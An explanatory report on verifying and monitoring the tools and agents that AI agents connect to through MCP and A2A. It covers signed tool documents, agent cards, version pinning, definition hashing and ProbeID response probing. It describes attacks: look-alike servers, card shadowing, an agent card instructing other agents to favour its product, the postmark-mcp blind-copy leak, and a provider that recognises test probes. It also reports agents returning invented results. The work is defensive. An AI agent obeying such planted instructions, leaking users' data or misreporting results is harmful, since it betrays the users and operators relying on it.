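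The system passed all 48 automated tests that Metere ran. In one group, the host refused 31 disguised or altered tool names and accepted only the two names on its list. It also admitted two valid documents and refused 12 invalid ones, each at the expected check.

Metere then used a small open model, Llama 3.2, to generate more attacks. It produced 27,025 different tool names that weren't on the list, with tricks such as extra spaces, similar-looking characters and added commands. It also produced 14,378 different forged documents. The host refused all the names and documents, and none of the refused tool calls led to any network traffic.

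These numbers are less impressive than they look because the host compares tool names exactly and the model had no trusted private key, so even a much better model should have failed. Metere makes this point too. The campaign was useful mainly as a search for programming errors, and it didn't cover cases where a trusted signer vouches for the wrong company.

Both versions of Enclawed use the system. In a live test with Google's Gmail server, it called a permitted tool and blocked another. Metere designed the system and ran the tests. It was still a proposal as a general MCP extension in June 2026. Metere writes that it had not yet been submitted to the protocol's maintainers, although the paper's acknowledgements mention a companion proposal in the MCP project's repository.

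### Signed agent cards

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent delegate a task to another agent, often one that a different company runs. Google released it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it. If AcmePay offered a payment agent through A2A, it would describe that agent in an agent card, a JSON document normally published at a fixed path on the company's domain. The card contains the agent's name, description, skills, endpoints and login requirements.

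The rules for signing cards are fairly new. According to *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), cards gained a signature field in version 0.3 of A2A, and version 1.0 specified how to produce and check signatures. The provider converts the card to canonical form and signs it. The client, meaning the agent or software that wants to delegate the task, converts its copy the same way and verifies the signature.

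Because the card contains the endpoints, its signature covers them too. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the endpoint. That change invalidates the signature. If the attacker leaves the card unchanged, a client that follows it will send the payment to the real AcmePay.

The client still needs to get the public key from a reliable source. The signature can include a web address for the key, and in Ghumare's example that address is on the agent's own domain. A client that accepted any such address would also accept a card that the look-alike had signed with its own key and published at acme-pay.example. Ghumare therefore advises developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

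Signing cards is optional in A2A, and clients are only advised to verify signatures when a card has them, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which cites the specification as it stood on 2 November 2026. The operator of a look-alike can therefore easily avoid the check by publishing an unsigned card. Signatures protect a client only if it refuses unsigned cards, at least for sensitive tasks such as payments.

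Developers also have to turn the checks on. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes signing and verification as options that developers must enable separately.

### Binding a card to the program that serves it

Inside a company, a rogue program could present another agent's card as its own. Red Hat's *Who’s really calling?* (2026) compares this to printing a business card that claims its owner is a doctor. Red Hat is helping to build Kagenti, which manages agents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in containers. Kagenti ties each card to the program that is allowed to serve it:

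1. An administrator's policy determines which SPIFFE identity may serve the card. The identity includes the program's Kubernetes service account.
2. When the program starts, a helper obtains its certificate from SPIRE and uses the matching private key to sign the card.
3. Kagenti verifies the signature and traces the certificate back to the company's own SPIRE authority.
4. It reads the SPIFFE identity from the certificate and compares it with the expected one.

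If a program under a different service account published AcmePay's internal payment card as its own, the identities wouldn't match. In audit mode, Kagenti records the mismatch but still trusts the card, so a company can find mistakes before it starts blocking traffic. In strict mode, it marks the card as untrusted and can cut the program off from most of the network.

This check can't detect a false card inserted into the right program. If an attacker controls the system that builds the payment agent, the agent will still run under the correct service account, and its false card will receive a valid signature. Red Hat is exploring a second signature, made when the software is built, to show which build process produced the card. An attacker who controlled that process could presumably obtain this signature too.

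Kagenti's current code includes the binding and card signing, but the build signature and detailed rules about which agents may call one another were still only planned in May 2026. Red Hat presents this as work in progress, outside its supported products, and reports no attack tests. Like other uses of SPIFFE inside one organisation, this system wouldn't help the small firm identify an outside payment agent.

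### Choosing whose signatures to accept

The host can use AcmePay's signature only if it already trusts AcmePay's key or someone who vouches for that key. Metere lets whoever runs the host choose which sources to trust, including a fixed set of keys, certificate authorities and public logs. That choice can determine whether the look-alike gets in, even if the host performs every check correctly.

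The firm could keep the look-alike out by copying AcmePay's key from a contract, but it would have to do this for every provider. If the contract also contains AcmePay's address, an ordinary allowlist already provides much of the benefit. The signature mainly adds protection against a mistake in the list or, in ETDI, against someone who alters the tool definitions without access to the signing key.

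The host's maker could supply the keys instead, as ETDI allows. A small firm would then get protection without doing any research, but a few software companies would decide which providers could reach their users.

If a signing authority issued certificates to anyone who controls a domain, the operator of acme-pay.example could get one, just as it could register with ANS. It could then sign an accurate document about its own server. If the host trusted that authority for restricted data, the look-alike would pass all eight of Metere's checks.

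Metere's levels let a firm apply stricter checks to riskier tools. The development version of Enclawed includes a community key that is valid only for servers up to the internal level. A firm could accept such a key for a small provider's weather tool but require a key it had checked itself before sending a payment.

The levels don't limit which companies a signer may vouch for, and none of the eight checks compares the signer with the publisher named in the document. If the firm trusted a calendar company's key for restricted data, that company or someone who stole its key could sign a document for mcp.acme-pay.example that named AcmePay as the publisher. Nguyen and Husain's rule that each authority may vouch only for its own organisation would prevent this.

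*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader solution, a Secure Model Context Protocol with a trusted registry for users, agents, servers, models and datasets. Each would receive a 32-character identity code and a digital credential, and agents and services would authenticate each other before exchanging data. Every call would carry a record of who had authorised it. As with other registries, somebody would have to investigate applicants. The paper supports the proposal with worked examples and a list of the threats it should address.

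### Providers that sign nothing

Public MCP servers, including Google's, don't publish Metere's signed document. A host that insisted on one would refuse Gmail.

Enclawed avoids this problem with a local connector for Google's services. The connector's signed file lists the approved address of the Gmail server and a few approved tools, such as searching messages and creating drafts. The host then doesn't check for a document from Google. Metere considers the connector's signature equivalent, but it comes from the user's side and contains no statement by Google. The host identifies Google by its web address and certificate, as it would with an ordinary allowlist. The case that inspired the design therefore works without a signature from Google.

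A small provider can create a key and sign a document cheaply, but persuading customers, host makers or an authority to accept the key is harder. If hosts hide unsigned tools, honest newcomers may lose users to companies whose keys are already accepted. If hosts only display warnings, users will see them constantly while most services remain unsigned, and may start to ignore them.

Metere argues that MCP should adopt a single format so that a provider could publish one document for all hosts. This would make signing more worthwhile, but each host would still have to decide whether to trust the provider's key.

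*Cartograph* (2026) describes a way to sign tool descriptions without the provider's help. The operator of the agent system produces its own description of each server and its tools, adds the server's endpoint and publisher, and signs the result. The operator may use the provider's text as a hint but never copies it word for word. Signing 22 of these descriptions took less than 50 milliseconds, so the technical overhead is small.

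This would stop the look-alike from directly controlling the text the model reads. The operator would still need to find out which address belongs to AcmePay, and a misleading hint from the provider could affect the operator's description.

### Withdrawing trust

A signed document can remain valid after the facts it states have changed. If AcmePay sells its domain, the new owner can keep serving the old document from mcp.acmepay.example. The signature will still be correct and the host name will still match. The new owner doesn't need AcmePay's signing key, because the check doesn't require the server to prove it has the key.

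Metere's system lets the firm set an expiry date for each signer's key. Expiry dates for individual documents and an online service for revoking keys are future work. Until then, the firm would have to remove a stolen key from its trust root. The strict version of Enclawed locks the trust root at startup so that an attacker can't add a key, which presumably means an administrator must restart the software to remove one.

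Other proposals include ways to withdraw trust sooner. In the OAuth version of ETDI, an identity provider could revoke a tool's credentials, and in SMCP, the registry could lock or revoke a provider's account. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signing a separate document for each tool request, with information about how recent it is. The software would verify this document before running the tool, which would make an old approval harder to reuse. These methods all depend on somebody noticing the problem and on the host receiving the update or checking the date.

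### Signed providers that mislead or misbehave

A provider can sign a false statement. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) identifies eleven weaknesses in A2A that would remain even if everyone followed the specification and enabled every optional safeguard, including signed cards. In one, an agent advertises a skill it doesn't have, receives confidential data for the task and returns invented results. The protocol doesn't flag this as an error, because agents describe their own skills and nobody has to confirm them.

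Software can examine a card's wording as well as its signature. For *We Have All the Cards* (2026), Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales searched 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction for other agents to make its product their top recommendation for certain requests. A signature would have shown who published the instruction, but other agents could still have read it.

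The researchers then gave the cards to nine language models. GPT-5.5 identified 89.3% of the suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught every bad card but also flagged 45.7% of the harmless ones, so it would be a poor choice for automatic screening. The reviewers had judged only the text, so the results don't show whether the agents behaved as described. This kind of check also can't recognise a look-alike that copies a genuine card's wording.

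Malicious code can carry a valid signature. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues built a signed document-reading tool that did its advertised job while leaking confidential data from earlier calls. The tool hid the data in requests to a destination the security policy allowed. A security program from Meta blocked direct transfers to an unlisted destination but missed this leak in every trial.

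Aun and colleagues propose running each call in a temporary copy of the tool that receives only the data its destination is allowed to receive. They detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, though they designed both the defence and the tests. Their method requires control over the machine where the tool runs, so it suits local servers. AcmePay runs its payment server on its own machines, so the firm's host can only limit which tools the agent calls there and what data it sends.

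## Detecting a service that changes after it was approved

Most of the checks described so far happen when somebody approves a service or when the host connects to it. AcmePay could pass all of them and install different software the next day. The clearest example among MCP servers is postmark-mcp, the npm copy of Postmark's email server, which behaved normally until its developer released a version that stole email.

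### How postmark-mcp changed

A developer outside Postmark copied the code of the company's own server, which lets an agent send email through Postmark. Koi Security, which discovered the theft, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 of the copy worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every email.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September 2025. The developer released version 1.0.16 two days later, according to The Hacker News (2025), and version 1.0.18 the same day. Koi published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. A public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed the next day. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation, but copies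 already on users' machines kept working and stealing email.

Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. This developer waited only about two days, so few users can have learned to trust the package through use. But anyone who inspected or tested it on 16 September would have found nothing wrong.

Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643. Koi guessed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. This treats every active download as a separate organisation, although one developer or automated system can download a package many times. Koi sells software that screens packages, so it has an interest in a large estimate, but the malicious line is in the code that Snyk published.

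An agent had no way to notice the change. Snyk found only one notable difference between the code of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, the line that added the blind copy. The `sendEmail` tool's schema had no field for blind copies, and after each email the tool returned a confirmation with the correct message number, recipient and subject. The server still reported its version to hosts as 1.0.0.

Users could have avoided the copy from the first day by asking Postmark or reading its list of official tools, because the company had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. That check wouldn't help if a genuine provider made the same change.

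### Pinning a version

For a local server, a host can pin the version the user approved. It records the package's name, exact version number and a hash of its files, then compares them with the package it is about to install or run. A host that had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would not have moved to 1.0.16 until somebody approved the update. A reviewer could then have compared the two versions and found the added line of code.

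A pin preserves whatever the user first approved, so somebody who installed the package on 18 September would have pinned the malicious version. It also preserves accidental flaws. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested two releases of DBHub, a database server. Version 0.22.2 changed a database even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 refused the same call. A firm that stayed with the older version to avoid unexpected changes would have kept the flaw.

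An approval can also go out of date quickly. In Kraishan's census, at least half of the servers that had changed their description, package or address first did so on the day they were published.

Pinning the main package doesn't pin the libraries it depends on. The published code of postmark-mcp listed five libraries, each with a range of acceptable versions, so installing the same release later could bring in different versions. A host can prevent this with a lockfile, which records the exact version and hash of every library.

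A remote server gives the host no package to pin. The host can record the server's address and the version number the server reports, but AcmePay can replace its software without changing either. Kraishan recommends that clients pin the host name in the address when they first use a server and warn the user if that name changes. This would catch a server that moved to a different host name under the same registry name, but not a software change behind the same address.

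### Hashing a tool definition

A host can also check whether the text the model reads has changed, as in ETDI but without signatures. When the user approves AcmePay's tools, the host stores a hash of each tool's name, description and schema. It recalculates the hashes each time it fetches the tool list, and hides any tool whose hash has changed until somebody reviews the new text.

The host can detect changes by comparing a tool's current definition with the one that somebody approved. This works for both local and remote servers and needs no help from the provider. It would stop an attack that Metere describes, in which a server shows a harmless schema when it first connects and alters it before the agent makes a call. The host should keep comparing against the approved definition rather than the most recent one, because an attacker can make a series of small changes that each look innocent,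 as *MCP-38* warns.

*MCP-38* stated in March 2026 that MCP clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. Some developer toolkits can now report such changes. Vercel's AI SDK, for example, can hash each tool's title, description and schema and report differences.

Most of these alerts will concern ordinary maintenance. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a study of how servers evolve, found that by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools it first recorded and withdrawn another 22.1%. To spare users constant warnings, a host could show exactly which words changed and require review only for tools that send money or data.

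In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed a registry for 89 days and found that a company trying to save time by re-examining only the servers that have changed most often would miss descriptions that need another look. Bharti recommends tying each approval to the exact content and checking all servers periodically.

Neither measure detects a remote service that changes its behavior but keeps the same definition. Kim and Kang found such a change in genuine software, between two releases of the reference server for Git, a version control program. Both releases gave the relevant tool the same definition, but only the older one let a particular argument create a file. The newer release was safer, but the definition would also have stayed the same if the developers had introduced the fault instead of fixing it.

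### Changes while a call waits for approval

A service can also change after the model writes a call but before a server carries it out. Suppose the agent prepares a payment and the bookkeeper approves it an hour later. If AcmePay replaces its software during that hour, the same call may have a different effect.

Kim and Kang demonstrated this with GitHub's server, which makes new code repositories private by default in version 1.4 but public by default in version 1.3. They had a model use version 1.4's definition to write a call that didn't specify whether the repository should be private, then switched back to version 1.3 before releasing the call. Every call held back this way requested a public repository.

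One remedy records which release of the service supplied the tool definition the model used and, where appropriate, one later release that may carry out the call instead. Software then checks what that particular call would do under the later release. In a test with six pending calls, this method completed the three that would still create private repositories and blocked the three that would have created public ones, while a strict version pin, which accepts only the original release, blocked all six.

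This method requires access to the source code and control over how calls reach the servers, so it suits a company's internal systems better than the small firm's connection to AcmePay. The firm can get some protection more simply by having the agent specify every important argument in its calls. When Kim and Kang's calls explicitly specified a private repository, both versions created one.

### ProbeID: testing what the tool returns

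Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, propose checking a tool's answers as well as its definition. Suppose AcmePay has a tool called `quote_fee`, which takes an amount and a currency and returns the fee. ProbeID would test it like this:

1. At admission, while the firm trusts the tool, software uses the schema to generate valid test inputs, called probes. These include extreme values and the different options the schema allows. In the main agent test, each tool had up to 512.
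2. The software sends all the probes to the tool and stores the answers. It first removes fields that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the remaining fields in a standard order.
3. Later, it draws a secret random sample of the stored probes and sends them to the tool again. If several tools might be the genuine one, it sends the same sample to all of them.
4. It scores each new answer against the stored one, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. If one of five simple fields differs, the score is 0.2. It then averages the scores for each tool.
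5. If there is only one tool, the software accepts it when the average is low enough. If there are several, it picks the one with the lowest average, provided that this is low enough and clearly below the next lowest. Otherwise it abstains, and the host can refuse the call or ask a person.

A hash of a tool's definition can't reveal a change that leaves the definition the same. When Chen and colleagues gave altered tools the same definitions as the genuine ones, choosing by hash was no better than guessing.

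### How many probes are enough

The number of probes depends mainly on how differently the wrong tools behave. Let *g* be the margin, meaning the smallest difference between the expected average score of a wrong tool and that of the genuine one. Let *N* be the number of candidates and *d* the probability of error that the firm will tolerate. If the software must always choose the candidate with the lowest average, Chen and colleagues prove that it will choose correctly with probability at least 1 − *d* when the number of probes *m* satisfies

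*m* > (2/*g*²) ln(2*N*/*d*)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that a tool's measured average differs from its expected value by *e* or more with probability at most 2exp(−2*me*²). The probability that at least one of the *N* candidates' averages is that far off is at most 2*N*exp(−2*me*²). If every average is within half the margin, *g*/2, of its expected value, the genuine tool must have the lowest average. Setting *e* to *g*/2 and requiring this bound to be below *d* gives the formula.

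With a margin of 0.5, a tolerated error of 0.05 and 10 candidates, the right-hand side is 8 × ln(400), or about 47.9, so 48 probes are enough. With 100 candidates, it is 8 × ln(4,000), or about 66.4, so the software needs 67. Ten times as many candidates therefore require only 19 more probes, although every candidate has to answer every probe. Reducing the margin to 0.1 raises the number of probes for 10 candidates from 48 to 1,199.

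The guarantee requires that the genuine tool is among the candidates, that the software chooses the probes at random, and that one probe does not affect the answer to another. If the software may abstain, the same approach keeps the probability of a wrong choice below 5%, but it needs about four times as many probes to be sure of making a choice, or 192 probes for 10 candidates and a margin of 0.5.

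A firm that checks AcmePay's existing address has only one candidate, so it can compare it only with the stored answers. With 512 probes and a tolerated error of 0.05, ProbeID is guaranteed to refuse an altered tool at least 95% of the time only if its margin is above about 0.12. With 32 probes, the margin must be above about 0.48.

### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues first tested ProbeID on recorded answers from real tools. They placed each genuine tool among up to eight copies that shared its description but returned altered values or left out a field. With two to eight copies and at most 12 probes, ProbeID chose the genuine tool in 95.6% of cases. With eight copies, methods that chose by description were right in 11.1% of cases, the rate expected from guessing.

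In this test, ProbeID had to choose every time, and the researchers counted ties as errors. All the errors with two or more copies were ties, in which a copy had answered every available probe the same way as the genuine tool. With thresholds based on the researchers' theory, ProbeID made no wrong choices in the cases with eight copies, but it reached a decision in only 15.3% of them, so twelve probes are evidently too few for much certainty.

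In the next test, an agent worked on 16 tasks in mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculation and scientific computing. The researchers replaced the servers with altered versions that kept the same names and definitions. They counted a task as affected if the agent received at least one value that the genuine server would not have returned. ProbeID reduced the number of affected tasks from 15 to 9, and two repeats of the experiment gave the same numbers. ProbeID never refused an unaltered tool.

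The benchmark scored every task as successful with or without the altered servers, so its scores didn't reveal the harm. A firm that judges its agent by whether tasks appear complete could miss a service that has started returning wrong values.

Chen and colleagues also recorded answers from 59 tools on 16 real servers and repeated the same probes over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, even though the version numbers stayed the same:

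- Three weather tools returned new weather information, as they should.
- A tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation gradually moved away from its original answers until, after 55 days, it had reached the maximum difference.
- Three tools changed their error messages after the researchers reinstalled them at the same versions. The servers accepted a range of versions of a validation library, and the messages came from that library.

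None of these changes was evidence of malice, so a firm can't treat every difference as an attack. The changes do confirm that a tool's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same. When the researchers later applied a simple automatic check to the final set of answers, it refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four that passed had just one recorded probe each, too little evidence for a refusal.

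### Simpler comparisons

Instead of computing ProbeID's graded score, a program can check whether each cleaned-up answer exactly matches the stored one and count the mismatches. Chen and colleagues found that this worked equally well on recorded answers without random variation.

In the agent test, exact equality needed far fewer probes. These are results from one run of each version:

| Comparison | Most probes per check | Wrong values received | Affected tasks | Probe calls in the whole run |
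|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Graded score | 32 | 35 | 13 of 16 | 8,398 |
| Graded score | 512 | 20 | 9 of 16 | 126,428 |
| Exact equality | 32 | 22 | 8 of 16 | 8,412 |

The difference between eight and nine tasks is too small to matter, but exact equality needed far fewer probes than the graded score. An altered unit conversion typically changed one of several fields in an answer, which was a small difference under the graded score but made the whole answer wrong under exact equality. The margin for exact equality was therefore four to five times as large, and the required number of probes falls with the square of the margin.

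Exact equality does badly when a genuine service's answers vary in ways the software isn't designed to handle. The researchers added ten changing fields whose names the clean-up step didn't recognise. With four copies to rule out, the accuracy of exact equality fell to 0.083, while the graded score stayed at 0.950. When individual values varied at random, a statistical comparison of the whole set of answers did better than either. A firm could reasonably use exact equality for a calculator and a more tolerant comparison for a search tool.

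A large language model that read the answers also identified tools about as accurately as ProbeID. It took 3.4 seconds per decision on a specialised processor, while the graded score took 3.5 milliseconds on an ordinary one. Neither figure includes the time the tools take to answer, which is often longer.

### Changes that the probes don't reach

Two altered tools passed every check in the agent test, however many probes ProbeID used. One calculated a property of a stored table of numbers. Its probes specified tables that didn't exist, so the genuine and altered tools returned the same error. The other converted several units at once, but the software could generate only seven different probes for it, and none used a conversion that had changed. Better probes might have caught both tools.

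A change that affects few calls is also hard to find. In a further test on 38 tools, Chen and colleagues altered the answers to one input in twenty. Of the 22 local tools with enough different inputs for a fair test, 14 passed the original thresholds even when all the stored probes were used. Stricter thresholds, which the researchers added after seeing the results, caught all 22. But every legitimate update that changed an answer also failed the stricter thresholds, and someone would have to investigate each failure and record new answers.

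Keeping the probes secret matters because an attacker who knows them can answer them correctly and misbehave on everything else. If 32 probes are random and secret, a copy that behaves properly on 90% of inputs has about a 3% chance of passing them all. That chance rises to 100% if the probes are always the same and the attacker has seen them.

This protects a firm better against an outsider than against its own provider. If AcmePay runs the tool remotely, its servers receive every probe the firm sends during approval. A dishonest operator could save the probes and keep returning the old answers to them after changing the tool. The operator might also recognise a burst of odd requests as a test. Chen and colleagues don't claim protection against someone who observes the probes and adapts. The firm could hide the probes among normal requests or add new ones over time, but it needs a trusted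 answer to compare against for each new probe.

The first answers must also come from a tool that no attacker controls. Otherwise, ProbeID will accept an attacker's version and may later refuse the genuine one. Recording the answers also takes many calls, and the researchers made 76,174 for the four servers in the agent test.

Some services will not respond when a host tests them. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks, largely because of faulty updates. A host should treat no response as a failed check, at least for payments, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the test by making the server stop responding whenever it recognises a test.

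### Tools that act on the world

Probing `quote_fee` is fairly safe because asking for a fee doesn't change anything, but testing `send_payment` the same way would send real money. Chen and colleagues therefore limit probes to read-only tools or to a sandbox, which is a test copy that the software can reset.

The reset mattered in a test of a tool that adds to a running total on each call. When the checks reused the same copy, even the genuine tool no longer matched its earlier answers, so ProbeID abstained every time. With a fresh copy for each check, ProbeID identified the genuine tool in all 30 trials. A fresh copy also exposed a storage tool that silently ignored attempts to replace an existing value.

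AcmePay would have to provide such a test copy of its remote payment service, so its operator would know which calls were tests and could cheat only in the live service. Chen and colleagues also describe TrustShiftProbe, which compares a server's ordinary answers with those it gave while the user trusted it. This avoids test payments but still relies on what the server returns.

ProbeID can't detect a tool that leaks data while answering correctly. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp would probably have passed, because its replies differed from earlier ones only in the message number, which is new for every email. A firm could have found the extra recipient by running the server in a test environment and examining the outgoing emails, and anyone could have found the new line by comparing the code with the previous version.

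Users of the live package could also search their email logs for suspicious activity, as Postmark advised, because the look-alike sent its email through Postmark's genuine service. The blind copies were sent from the users' own accounts, so the server's author could not hide them by changing what the server returned to the agent. Similarly, the small firm can compare AcmePay's receipts with its own bank statement and ask the supplier whether the money arrived, although by then the payment has gone.
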